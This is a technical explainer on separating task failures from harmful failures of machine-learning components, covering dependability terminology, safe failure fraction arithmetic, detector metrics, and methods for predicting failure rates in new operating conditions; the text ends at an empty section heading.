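# Task failures and harmful failures of machine-learning components in safety-critical systems

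## The engineering vocabulary of failure and the basics of learned perception

Many safety-critical systems, meaning systems whose malfunction can injure people or damage property or the environment, now use machine-learning components. The most common use is perception. For example, a neural network takes in camera images and outputs the positions of the pedestrians in them. Any such component will sometimes be wrong, and how much an error matters depends on what the rest of the system does in response.

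Suppose a delivery robot carrying groceries stops ten metres short of the customer's door on Monday and stays there until someone fetches it. On Tuesday it delivers the groceries but knocks down a pedestrian on the way. Monday's halt is a task failure because the robot did not complete its job but broke no safety constraint, which is a condition such as "never touch a person". Tuesday's collision is a harmful failure, even though the groceries arrived. Judged by completed deliveries, Tuesday would look better than Monday. An accuracy figure for the robot's pedestrian detector would not distinguish the two failures, because it combines the mistakes that caused them.

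### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers had terms for most of this long before machine learning. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions, which grew out of work on terminology that began in 1980. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. Correctness is judged by what the system is for, which a written specification can get wrong. A robot may therefore meet its specification in full and still fail because the specification left something out.

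Suppose the robot's developers trained its detector on almost no pictures of people lying down. That gap is a fault, and it can stay dormant for months. Then a man lies on the pavement to repair a bicycle, the detector outputs nothing, and the robot's internal map shows free space where he is. The map now contains an error, and if the robot drives into him, the collision is a failure.

The chain often breaks before that point. An ultrasonic sensor in the bumper may detect the man, or the next camera image may show him from a better angle, so that a correct detection replaces the mistake. Avižienis and colleagues list both possibilities, and they count unplanned redundancy as well as deliberate redundancy.

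The scheme also applies to components within a larger system. When the detector misses the man, the detector has failed, but the robot as a whole so far has only an internal fault. A wrong output of the learned component is a component error, whatever its consequences.

### Reliability, availability and safety

Dependability includes reliability, availability and safety. Avižienis and colleagues define it as the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. They also give a more practical test, which is that a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Reliability is continuity of correct service, availability is readiness for correct service, and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.

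A failure is minor when the harm it causes is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude larger or too great to compare with that benefit. Delivering groceries late is a minor failure, while breaking someone's hip is not. Harmful failure is a somewhat broader category than catastrophic failure. For example, a robot that brushes someone's coat at walking pace has broken the rule against touching people, but the failure is not catastrophic.

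*Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, 2001) describes safety as reliability with respect to catastrophic failures. It groups correct service and all non-catastrophic failures into a single safe state. Reliability measures the time until the system first leaves correct service, and safety measures the time until it first leaves the safe state. If a robot first stalls on its 12th delivery and first injures someone on its 4,000th, its time to failure is 12 deliveries and its time to catastrophic failure is 4,000.

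That measure gives no credit for deliveries. A robot that never leaves the depot will never have a catastrophic failure, but its availability is zero. Avižienis and colleagues give availability and safety as an example of conflicting attributes that designers have to trade against each other. Stopping can also be harmful, so an automated vehicle that cannot continue seeks a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, rather than simply halting where it is. Measuring success, task failure and harmful failure separately shows the trade-off between availability and safety.

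Reliability can also be a misleading measure of safety. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on machine learning in production, borrows an example from the engineer Nancy Leveson. Thickening the walls of a tank of flammable gas makes it less likely to burst, and therefore more reliable, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A thin-walled tank with a relief valve may be safer. Similarly, a more accurate detector makes fewer mistakes, but each remaining mistake can do as much harm as before.

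Safety engineers weigh the severity of harm along with its frequency. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a function of both. No system has zero risk, and the report counts a system as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates.

### Safe and dangerous failures in hardware

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that deals with protective functions in electrical and electronic equipment, such as emergency stops. Its base standard is IEC 61508. Practitioners already classify hardware failures by consequence. In *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, Lundteigen (2026) describes a dangerous failure as one that impedes or disables a safety action, and a safe failure as one that triggers the action when it isn't needed and leaves the equipment in its safe state.

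Whether a failure is safe or dangerous depends on how the component is used. If the switch that controls a saw's motor sticks open, the motor gets no power, which is safe. The dangerous failure is sticking closed, because the blade keeps turning after the operator presses stop. If the same switch controls a pump that feeds fire sprinklers, sticking open is the dangerous failure. Lundteigen gives the example of a valve that fails to close, which is dangerous if closing is the safety action and safe otherwise. She concludes that nobody can label a failure without knowing the context.

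Engineers then divide failures again by whether diagnostics reveal them. An undetected dangerous failure is the worst kind, because a switch that has silently welded itself shut behaves normally until the moment someone needs to stop the saw. Here are some invented rates for the switch:

| What fails | Class | Failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Switch sticks open | Safe | 50 |
| Switch sticks closed, diagnostics report it | Dangerous, detected | 30 |
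| Switch sticks closed, nothing reports it | Dangerous, undetected | 20 |

The safe failure fraction is the share of these failures that either lead to the safe state or come to light at once:

$$\text{SFF} = \frac{\lambda_S + \lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_S + \lambda_{DD} + \lambda_{DU}} = \frac{50 + 30}{50 + 30 + 20} = 80\%$$

Each λ is a failure rate, with S for safe, DD for dangerous detected and DU for dangerous undetected.

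The fraction can rise even when the rate of undetected dangerous failures stays the same. A worse switch that sticks open ten times as often, 500 times per billion hours, would raise the fraction to 530/550, or 96%. The saw would break down far more often, and the rate of undetected dangerous failures would still be 20 per billion hours. Counting irrelevant failures as safe has a similar effect. Adding 100 burnt-out indicator lamps to the original table would raise the fraction from 80% to 90%.

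IEC 61508 uses the safe failure fraction to decide how much redundancy a design needs. Lundteigen and Rausand (2009), in *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508*, asked whether such rules have the intended effect. The next edition tightened them. According to O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*, it stressed that only failures that force a safe state count as safe. It also added a second route, which lets designers ignore the fraction if they provide a minimum of redundancy and have adequate failure data from users. The draft of the coming edition, iTeh Standards' *prEN IEC 61508-2:2025* (2025), still covers the fraction. Anyone who scores a learned component by the share of its failures that are harmless will face the same arithmetic problem, so they need to assess the rate of harmful failures separately.

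### From camera to brakes

In a car or a delivery robot, perception starts with cameras, and often with radar and lidar sensors. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. A detector, usually a deep neural network, turns each image into a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Other software links each object's boxes from one image to the next. A planner uses the result to choose a path and a speed, and a controller turns these into steering and braking commands.

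Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an aircraft example of this chain. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, a neural network searches each image for "No Entry" signs, and a braking controller can then alert the crew. Between the network and the controller, a confirmation step collects the results for twelve images and accepts the sign only if enough of them, in any order, contain a detection. A single missed image is a component error that has no further effect, but if the network misses the sign in too many of the twelve images, the crew gets no alert.

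At the top taxi speed of 15.4 metres per second, the twelve images have to fit into a little over a second. The network must find the sign from at most 85 metres away. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, the aircraft travels 46 metres in that time and another 20 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves about 19 metres for detection.

Pai's system is a backup for a pilot who is also watching for signs, but an automated car has no one else watching. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives special attention to complete misses, because a vehicle that has not detected an object does not respond to it at all and may hit it at full speed.

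### Counting a detector's mistakes

A false positive occurs when a detector reports an object that is not there, and a false negative occurs when it misses one that is present. Testers count both by comparing the detector's boxes with boxes drawn by hand. They accept a detection as correct when the overlap between the two boxes is a large enough share of the total area they cover, often at least half.

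Suppose a set of test images contains ten pedestrians and the detector reports eight. Six reports are correct and two are false positives, perhaps a poster and a bollard, so the detector has missed four pedestrians. Precision, the share of reports that are correct, is 6/8, or 0.75. Recall, the share of real pedestrians found, is 6/10, or 0.60.

Precision and recall both depend on how confident the detector must be before a report counts. The table lists the eight reports from most to least confident. Each row gives the precision and recall when only that report and those above it count.

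| Report | Correct? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | yes | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 3 | yes | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 4 | no | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 5 | yes | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 6 | yes | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 7 | no | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 8 | yes | 0.75 | 0.60 |

A developer who keeps only the top three reports gets perfect precision but misses seven people. Average precision summarizes the whole table in one number without requiring a cut-off. Each of the ten pedestrians contributes the precision at the row where the detector found that person, or zero if it never did. The average of the ten values is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.80 + 0.83 + 0.75) / 10, or about 0.54. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the curve, but the idea is the same.

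Each of the ten pedestrians counts equally in all of these numbers. Average precision is 0.54 whether the four pedestrians the detector missed are all standing behind a fence across the street or one of them is a child two metres in front of the robot.

### What is different about a learned component

Programmers write conventional safety software to a specification, and reviewers can check the code against it. Nobody can write a full specification of what a pedestrian looks like in an image, because people push prams, wear costumes and may be partly hidden behind vans. Developers instead supply labelled examples, and a training algorithm adjusts millions of numerical parameters until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. The examples take the place of the specification, but they are incomplete. The National Academies point out that even a network that makes no mistakes on its training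 data is not guaranteed to be correct on new images.

Unlike a pressure gauge, a trained detector does not come with a specification of how wrong it can be. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that YOLO, a widely used object detector, and LaneNet, a lane-finding network, both lack such a specification. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) adds that learned perception is vulnerable to weather, lighting and geography.

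Developers respond by limiting where the system may run. The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which they designed it. For the delivery robot, these might be the pavements of one district, in daylight, without snow. The domain does not specify how often each situation within it occurs. The operating conditions are the probability distribution of situations that the robot actually meets in use, which can differ from the distribution in the tests.

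Machine learning and conventional safety engineering have very different standards for reliability. The National Academies compare an error rate of 5%, which they call excellent on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, with failure rates below one in a billion for critical conventional subsystems. The comparison is loose because the first figure is per image and safety engineers usually state the second per hour of operation, but the gap is large in any units.

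There is also a dispute over whether failure rates make sense for software. Hardware wears out at random times, but a software bug produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur, and only a change to the design removes it. Engineers call such failures systematic. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) therefore argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible, and that trying to do so distracts from the design flaws behind the failures. Pai reports that aviation guidelines likewise avoid failure probabilities for software and ask for a rigorous development process.

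A trained network whose parameters no longer change is systematic in just this sense. Give it the same image twice and it makes the same mistake twice. Pai nevertheless defines a failure probability for it, by placing the randomness in the inputs:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Here x runs over all possible inputs, Pr(x) is the probability of meeting x in use, and **1**<sub>f</sub>(x) equals 1 if the network f gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. The sum is the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong. This avoids the objection that software does not fail at random, because the randomness is entirely in what the camera films. The objection that a single rate gives no information about causes still holds.

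Under this definition, a learned component's failure probability holds only for a particular distribution of inputs. Suppose a detector is wrong on every image with a low sun behind the pedestrian and right on all others. If such images make up 1% of what the robot's camera records, the failure probability is 0.01. On a west-facing street in winter, where they make up 20%, the same network has a failure probability of 0.20. Pai makes a careful description of the input distribution a key requirement in defining the operational design domain.

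## Success, task failure and harmful failure as three measured outcomes

Pai's failure probability counts every wrong output the same, whether it makes a robot stall or hit someone. In *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019) measure these two consequences separately. In effect, they extend engineers' distinction between safe and dangerous hardware failures to neural networks.

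The three outcomes apply to whole scenarios rather than single images. A scenario combines one set of surroundings with one goal, such as "reach the loading bay while a forklift crosses at walking pace". The network may run once or hundreds of times in a scenario, but only the scenario's outcome is scored. It is a success if the system completes the task without harm, and otherwise a task failure or a harmful failure.

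### The three measures

Let x be a scenario and p<sub>O</sub>(x) the probability of meeting it under operating conditions O. For a trained network π, the indicator π(x) equals 1 if the scenario ends in success and 0 otherwise. Two more indicators, π<sup>T</sup>(x) and π<sup>H</sup>(x), do the same for task failure and harmful failure. Each measure is the average of one indicator over the operating conditions:

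$$D_O(\pi) = \sum_x p_O(x)\,\pi(x) \qquad U^T_O(\pi) = \sum_x p_O(x)\,\pi^T(x) \qquad U^H_O(\pi) = \sum_x p_O(x)\,\pi^H(x)$$

D is ML Dependability, the probability that the network completes its task without harm. U<sup>T</sup> is Task Undependability, the probability of a task failure, and U<sup>H</sup> is Harmful Undependability, the probability of a harmful failure. Every scenario has exactly one of the three outcomes, so the three indicators add up to 1 for each x, and therefore

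$$D_O(\pi) + U^T_O(\pi) + U^H_O(\pi) = 1$$

The subscript O indicates that all three measures, like Pai's failure probability, hold only for stated conditions. Under the test conditions, ML Dependability is the share of tests that succeeded, which most people would call accuracy.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same rule to robots controlled by general-purpose AI models. It sorts each run into harm, safe success or safe incomplete, and it checks for harm first, so a harmful run counts as harm even if the robot completes the task. Potential harm also counts as harm, for example when a robot carries a knife over a person's hand. If the instruction is dangerous, such as putting a phone in water, a refusal counts as a success, so those tasks cannot end as safe incomplete.

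### What a fourth outcome would add

Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles*, had already scored autonomous vehicles on mission and safety separately. That gives four outcomes:

| | Safety objectives met | A safety objective broken |
|---|---|---|
| Mission completed | Total success | Mission success |
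| Mission not completed | Safety success | Total failure |

*Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) describes simulated runs of each kind. An underwater vehicle had to survey several areas, surface to transmit data within a time window, keep out of a no-go area and return to a recovery point. In one run it finished the mission but got stuck between the no-go area and some barriers. As its fuel ran down, its rule for getting home overrode its rule against entering the no-go area, and it drove through the area, but the run was still a mission success. In another run the vehicle never got past a barrier, and the outcome was total failure.

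O'Brien and colleagues would call both runs harmful failures. An engineer would want to separate them, because the first requires deciding which of two conflicting rules should take priority, while the second is a navigation fault. Merging them also hides how often the system completes its task. If ML Dependability is 90% and Harmful Undependability is 5%, the completion rate could be anywhere from 90% to 95%, depending on how many harmful runs reached the goal.

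For some current robots the range is much wider. In *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects on instruction, robots completed the task but broke a safety requirement in 23.9% of all runs. These made up 71% of the runs that completed the task, so only about one run in ten was both complete and safe. Harm can also be concentrated in failed runs. *SafeManip* (2026) compares risk per event that tests a safety rule, and by that measure failed runs were about 1.7 to 7 times as risky as successful ones. A robot that completes its tasks unsafely and a robot that causes harm while failing at them could have the same Harmful Undependability.

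Task failure can also combine different kinds of run, including those in which the robot stayed safe only by doing nothing. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checked for this by counting the safe failures in which the robot never touched anything. Their share was zero in 70 of 81 combinations of robot controller and task suite, and at most 7.2% in the rest, so idleness did not explain the controllers' safety scores.

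Merging the two harmful outcomes is defensible when deciding whether a system may operate at all, because a broken hip is just as bad whether or not the groceries are delivered. But the four separate outcomes are more useful for deciding what to repair, and recording them takes no extra work.

### A robot and a moving obstacle

O'Brien and colleagues tried their measures on a simulated robot that moves along a line between 0 and 50 inches from its base. Each second, a small neural network moves it five inches forward or back. The robot has 100 seconds to reach or pass a goal position while an obstacle crosses from right to left, with its lower edge 25 inches from the robot's base. Scenarios differ only in the obstacle's speed (0 to 10 inches per second), the time it starts moving (0 to 10 seconds) and the goal position (0 to 50 inches). The robot keeps moving after it reaches the goal, and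 only a collision ends the run early.

The network was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more points. The network received the positions of the robot and the obstacle, the obstacle's speed and the goal, with some noise added to imitate real sensors, but it had no clock.

The robot succeeded in 90.35% of 100,000 test scenarios drawn evenly from the whole range. Another 4.18% were task failures, and 5.47% were harmful failures, which here means collisions. Task failures occurred only when the obstacle moved at 0.80 inches per second or slower. The robot had learned to let the obstacle pass before going forward, and with a very slow obstacle it was still waiting when time ran out, although it could easily have gone first. Collisions occurred only when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away.

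The collisions are the more surprising result, because O'Brien and colleagues had weighted the points towards safety, deducting 50 for a collision and awarding 30 for reaching the goal. But a high enough chance of reaching the goal can outweigh that penalty. Going by those two numbers alone, a 63% chance of reaching the goal with a 37% chance of a collision still scores better on average than never reaching the goal, because 0.63 × 30 is slightly more than 0.37 × 50. The smaller rewards also favoured taking the risk, since a step towards the goal earned 5 points and a second in the obstacle's path lost only 2.

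The reward values cannot be the whole explanation. In most of the scenarios that ended in collision, the robot had enough time to let the obstacle pass and still reach the goal, so there was a higher-scoring strategy that training had not found. O'Brien and colleagues trace both kinds of failure to timing and suggest adding a clock. They claim that a perfect set of rewards is hard to find even for a robot that moves along a single line, but not that it is impossible.

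### The Safety Function

Instead of retraining the network, O'Brien and colleagues put a filter in front of it, which they call a Safety Function. Since every collision had involved a goal of 38.47 inches or more, the filter never lets the network see a goal beyond 37.97 inches, which is that threshold minus a margin of half an inch. The condition for success stayed the same, so the robot still had to reach the real goal. They then ran 100,000 new scenarios:

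| Outcome | Without the filter | With the filter | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 90.35% | 95.19% | +4.84 |
| Task failure | 4.18% | 4.81% | +0.63 |
| Harmful failure | 5.47% | 0.007% | −5.46 |

Collisions fell from about 5,470 to about 7, a factor of more than 700. Task failures rose slightly, as usually happens when a system is made more cautious. Successes also rose, which is unusual. A safety restriction normally stops a system from doing some things that would have ended well, so it replaces harmful failures with task failures and perhaps loses a few successes too. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised by the gain and do not expect Safety Functions to raise the success rate in general.

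It happened because of a quirk of this robot. When given a nearer goal, the network made the robot wait longer for the obstacle and then go as far forward as it could, past the false goal and often past the real one. If the robot had stopped at the goal it was given, it would have halted at 40 inches, the first of its five-inch steps beyond 37.97. The filter would then have been just as safe but far less useful, because the robot would have missed every goal further out, which is a fifth of all the test scenarios.

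The filter also worked only because one number happened to separate the dangerous scenarios from the rest. There is no such number to clip for a pedestrian detector that overlooks people in dark coats against dark hedges. The threshold was also only as good as the finite set of tests it came from, as the seven remaining collisions illustrate.

### Predicting failure rates in a new place

In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, a company tests a car's perception in Palo Alto and wants to use it in Seattle. The overall failure rates from Palo Alto will be wrong for Seattle because the weather differs. But the company knows how the car performed in rain and how often it rains in Seattle, so it can combine the two to estimate the failure rates there.

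First it divides the scenarios into regions r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>D</sub>, such as "dry" and "rain". The probability of harm in the new place is the probability of each region there, times the probability of harm within that region, added up over all regions:

$$U^H_O(\pi) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} p_O(r_d)\,\Pr_O(\text{harm} \mid r_d)$$

Weather records supply the first factor. Nobody knows the second, because the car has never driven in Seattle. The method replaces it with the share of harmful failures among the N<sub>d</sub> tests from the same region in Palo Alto:

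$$U^H_O(\pi) \approx \sum_{d=1}^{D} p_O(r_d)\,\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{i=1}^{N_d}\pi^H(x_i^d)$$

Here x<sub>i</sub><sup>d</sup> is the i-th test scenario in region d. ML Dependability and Task Undependability work the same way with their own indicators.

Here is an example with invented numbers for the delivery robot. Its developers ran 1,000 test deliveries, 800 on dry pavements and 200 in rain:

| Region | Tests | Success | Task failure | Harmful failure |
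|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 800 | 776 (97%) | 16 (2%) | 8 (1%) |
| Rain | 200 | 160 (80%) | 24 (12%) | 16 (8%) |
| All | 1,000 | 936 (93.6%) | 40 (4.0%) | 24 (2.4%) |

In a town where it rains during 60% of deliveries, the predicted rate of harmful failures is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 8% = 5.2%, more than double the earlier rate. The predicted rate of task failures is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 12% = 8.0%, and that of successes is 0.4 × 97% + 0.6 × 80% = 86.8%.

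The weak point is the replacement of the second factor. Suppose all 16 harmful failures in rain happened during downpours, which made up 50 of the 200 rainy tests. The rate of harm is then 32% in a downpour and zero in drizzle. If all the rain in the new town falls in downpours, the true figure is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 32% = 19.6%, almost four times the prediction, because "rain" was too coarse a region. The method is accurate only if performance hardly varies within a region, or if the mix of scenarios within the region is the same in both places.

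O'Brien and colleagues tested the method on their robot without the Safety Function. They divided the range of each variable into ten equal parts, which gave 1,000 regions across the three variables, with about 100 tests in each region. Then they predicted the three measures for four new sets of operating conditions and ran 100,000 simulations of each set to check the predictions.

| Conditions | Obstacle speed, inches per second | Goal, inches |
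|---|---|---|
| Tests | Uniform, 0 to 10 | Uniform, 0 to 50 |
| 1 | Uniform, 0 to 10 | Uniform, 0 to 30 |
| 2 | Uniform, 0 to 10 | Uniform, 30 to 50 |
| 3 | Bell curve, mean 3, standard deviation 2 | Uniform, 30 to 50 |
| 4 | Bell curve, mean 3, standard deviation 2 | Bell curve, mean 35, standard deviation 10 |

The first set of conditions avoids the far goals at which collisions happened, and the second concentrates on them. In the second set, goals between 30 and 50 inches are 2.5 times as common as in the tests. All collisions happened in that range, so Harmful Undependability should be about 2.5 × 5.47%, or 13.7%.

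All twelve predictions came within 2 percentage points of the observed results. They were less accurate when speeds followed a bell curve, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest using smaller regions in those cases. Setting every negative speed to zero may have contributed to the error, because it left about 7% of the obstacles in conditions 3 and 4 motionless, whereas speeds in the slowest slice of the tests were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

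An error of two percentage points is a good result when the measured rate is 5% or 14%. It would be too large for the robot with the Safety Function, whose harmful failure rate was 0.007%, almost 300 times smaller than the permitted error.

### Pedestrian detection

O'Brien and colleagues knew all three variables in the robot's world, but a street has far more. In *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021) applied the method to a pedestrian detector. They called the general task Network Generalization Prediction, which means predicting how a fixed network will perform in new conditions without labelled test data from those conditions.

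The experiment used Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, on Berkeley Deep Drive, a large collection of driving images from across the United States. Each pedestrian counted as found or missed, so the predicted quantity was recall. The experiment did not measure the three outcomes of the 2019 paper. No vehicle was driven, so no collision could occur, and a miss was only a component error. Safety was instead part of the description of each pedestrian, which classed people in the road, but not those on the pavement, as safety-critical.

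The main difficulty was choosing the regions, which they call contexts. They had nine candidate features:

- the time of day, the weather and the type of scene
- the brightness of the image and of the box around the pedestrian
- whether the pedestrian was in the road
- three counts of the pedestrians in the image (all of them, those in the road and those outside it)

Using all nine would have produced far more contexts than the test images could fill. So they added features one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest score:

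$$\Delta I = I(L, C_{\text{new}}) - \sum_{k} I(C_k, C_{\text{new}})$$

L records whether the detector missed the pedestrian, C<sub>new</sub> is the candidate feature and the C<sub>k</sub> are the features already chosen. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A feature scores well if it helps predict misses and does not repeat information from the chosen features. Image brightness ranked first, then whether the pedestrian was in the road, then the type of scene (city street, residential or highway). Time of day ranked only fifth, presumably because brightness already provides most of the same information, and weather was not in the top six.

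To decide how many features to keep, they split the test set in half at random 50 times and used one half to predict the recall in the other. Three features gave the smallest average error, 0.63%. With brightness divided into ten steps, this gave 60 contexts (10 × 2 × 3). If a context contained no test pedestrians, they assumed the detector would miss everyone in it.

The study estimated the miss rates from 10,000 images and predicted recall for groups of pedestrians in another 70,000, sorted by day or night and by small or large crowds. Actual recall in these groups ranged from 47% to 87%. The predictions were off by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points for people outside the road and by 2 to 5 points for people in it. The error was larger for one group, which contained only a single image.

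The prediction errors were larger for pedestrians in the road, whom a car is most likely to hit, because the test images contained too few of them. The images showed 11,169 pedestrians outside the road and 484 in it, or about 16 for each of the 30 contexts that involve the road. Several of those contexts had no pedestrians at all, and the worst-case assumption lowered the predicted recall. Actual recall was higher than predicted every time, so the errors were on the safe side.

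O'Brien and colleagues also used the same 60 contexts and miss rates to predict recall on two other datasets, JAAD, a set of driving videos from North America and Europe, and Cityscapes, which contains images from 50 German cities. But these predictions were consistently off by about 10 points, too low for JAAD and too high for Cityscapes. A prediction that is too high could lead someone to approve a detector that misses more people than expected.

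### When the operating conditions are uncertain

In both studies the researchers knew the operating conditions exactly. They invented the conditions for the robot, and for the main pedestrian predictions they counted how many people fell into each context in the same images whose recall they wanted to predict. A company about to enter a new city has only weather records and some guesses about the conditions there.

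One remedy is to include the uncertainty in the calculation. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for teams of AI agents built on language models. It estimates a failure probability for each kind of request, then combines these probabilities without assuming an exact mix of requests. The result is an interval, which narrows as usage data come in. If the developers of the delivery robot know only that it will rain during 40% to 70% of deliveries, the same approach gives a rate of harm between 3.8% and 5.9%.

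In *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction*, O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues (2022) presented a method that does not need a known distribution. Before a network makes its final decision, it turns each image into a long list of numbers, called the embedding. They fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about individual numbers in the embedding, to sort the test images into groups with similar outcomes. They then ran unlabelled images from the new place through the same tree and used the share that landed in each group in place of p<sub>O</sub>(r<sub>d</sub>). The method therefore needs no description of the weather and no labels for the new images. On pedestrian, skin-cancer and animal images, it gave the best predictions to that date in 13 of 15 tasks.

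If an image falls outside the range of the test images in its group, the method counts its outcome as unknown. A prediction might then be 80% correct, 8% wrong and 12% unknown. The method can also account for harm. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer may want to count a missed melanoma separately from a false alarm over a harmless mole, because only the miss endangers the patient.

### Hidden variables and empty regions

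The 2019 derivation assumes a fully observed domain, in which the listed variables determine the outcome. The simulated robot nearly meets this assumption, since only sensor noise affects the outcome besides speed, start time and goal. Images don't meet it, because a description like "a pedestrian at dusk in the rain" fits countless different pictures, and a detector will succeed on some and fail on others. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such domains to future work, even though their opening example is perception for cars.

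The practical approach is to use the average for each context and hope that it carries over. This approach fails if something outside the list changes, such as the camera or its position on the car. The 10-point bias on JAAD and Cityscapes probably measures this effect.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, come closest to continuing the 2019 approach. They too estimate performance in each situation and weight the situations by how often they occur, but they also track the uncertainty of each estimate. They tested a newer detector, YOLOv12, on the same Berkeley images. It found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, so its pooled recall was 0.65, with almost no statistical uncertainty. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 people and missed 17, and they estimated its recall at 0.25, with a very wide margin of uncertainty. Weighting the situations by frequency also gave an overall recall of 0.65,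 but with about 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled figure.

The method of Herd and colleagues also accounts for uncertainty about which situation the vehicle is in. If fog is 80% likely when the detector misses someone, the method adds 0.8 of a miss to the fog record and 0.2 to the other. The more often situations are confused with each other, the closer their separate results get to the pooled figure.

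Regions without any tests need a separate rule. The 2019 paper requires at least one test in every region. Developers can meet this requirement by drawing larger regions, but a larger region may combine downpours with drizzle and hide the difference between them. One test also provides very little evidence. The Berkeley test images contain a single truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The measured recall is therefore zero, but Herd and colleagues treat this result as almost no information.

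Adding variables quickly makes the shortage worse. Dividing each of three variables into ten slices gives 1,000 regions. Doing the same for the 18 variables in Mullins's underwater mission would give 10<sup>18</sup> regions, and even a million simulations would leave almost all of them empty. O'Brien and colleagues respond by keeping only the few variables that matter most. Mullins instead chose new simulations close to the boundaries where a small change in the scenario, such as moving an obstacle slightly, changes the outcome. This finds rare outcomes much faster than sampling evenly, but the share of failures among the tests no longer estimates the system's failure rate, because the tests deliberately include difficult cases.

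Software engineers have long distinguished operational testing from directed testing. As *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) explains for automated vehicles, only operational testing draws its cases from the operational profile, the software term for operating conditions. Re-weighting the results of some directed tests can provide estimates of failure rates. It corrects for an unusual mix of regions, but not for a search that picked out the hardest cases within each region.

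### Cell-based reliability assessment

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use the same weighted sum with much smaller regions. They want to know λ, the probability that a classifier gets its next random input wrong:

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

Op<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the input falls in cell i, and λ<sub>i</sub> is the probability of a mistake within that cell. Each cell is small enough that all inputs in it should have the same correct label. The cell size is set below the smallest distance measured between two examples with different labels. One labelled example then supplies the correct answer for its whole cell, and any number of slightly altered inputs can be generated around it. O'Brien and colleagues could only count the tests they had in a region,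 whereas this method generates new ones and so also measures how easily small disturbances cause the classifier to make mistakes.

The demonstration uses points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes. It divides the square into 250 × 250 cells and estimates each cell's weight from the density of the collected data. A plain average over the cells gives an error rate of 0.30%. The weighted average is 0.49%, because the data are densest near the border between the classes, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes.

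Unlike the 2019 paper, the method also provides an upper bound on the error rate. It combines the uncertainty of the weights with that of the cell error rates into a variance V(λ), and the bound with 97.5% confidence is

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda] + 1.96\sqrt{\mathbb{V}[\lambda]}$$

For the demonstration, Dong and colleagues report a variance of 0.000004 and a bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. These figures do not fit the formula, which gives a bound close to 0.9% for that variance. The published bound would be right only if the number they list as a variance is a standard deviation.

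When no labelled example falls in a cell, Dong and colleagues let the classifier label random points in it and treat the majority answer as correct. This is the most doubtful step in their method. It works as long as the classifier is better than chance in every cell. If the classifier is consistently wrong in a cell, as in a detector's blind spot, the majority answer is wrong too, and the classifier appears perfect there. They acknowledge the problem and suggest searching for bad regions or paying people to label more examples. The cautious rule from the pedestrian study counts every untested context as a total failure, so it errs towards overestimating failure.

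The number of dimensions becomes a problem again with images. A picture from the simulated underwater vehicle that Dong and colleagues also studied has 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, or almost 200,000 numbers. They compress each picture to eight numbers, estimate the weights in that eight-dimensional space and test only a random sample of its cells. The result therefore depends on how well the eight numbers represent what the vehicle encounters at sea.

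Dong and colleagues write that if the points in the square were traffic lights, calling a red light green would be safety-critical, while calling a green light red would only affect performance. Their demonstration adds the two kinds of error together, although the formula could handle them separately. Even separate rates would describe component errors, because the demonstration doesn't include a car that could act on them.

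Researchers have largely developed the two halves of the 2019 proposal separately. The work on re-weighting mostly predicts one kind of error at a time. Zhu and colleagues count harm and completion separately, but over a fixed list of tasks, and they do not try to predict the rates for a particular kitchen or warehouse.

### Harm as a yes-or-no question

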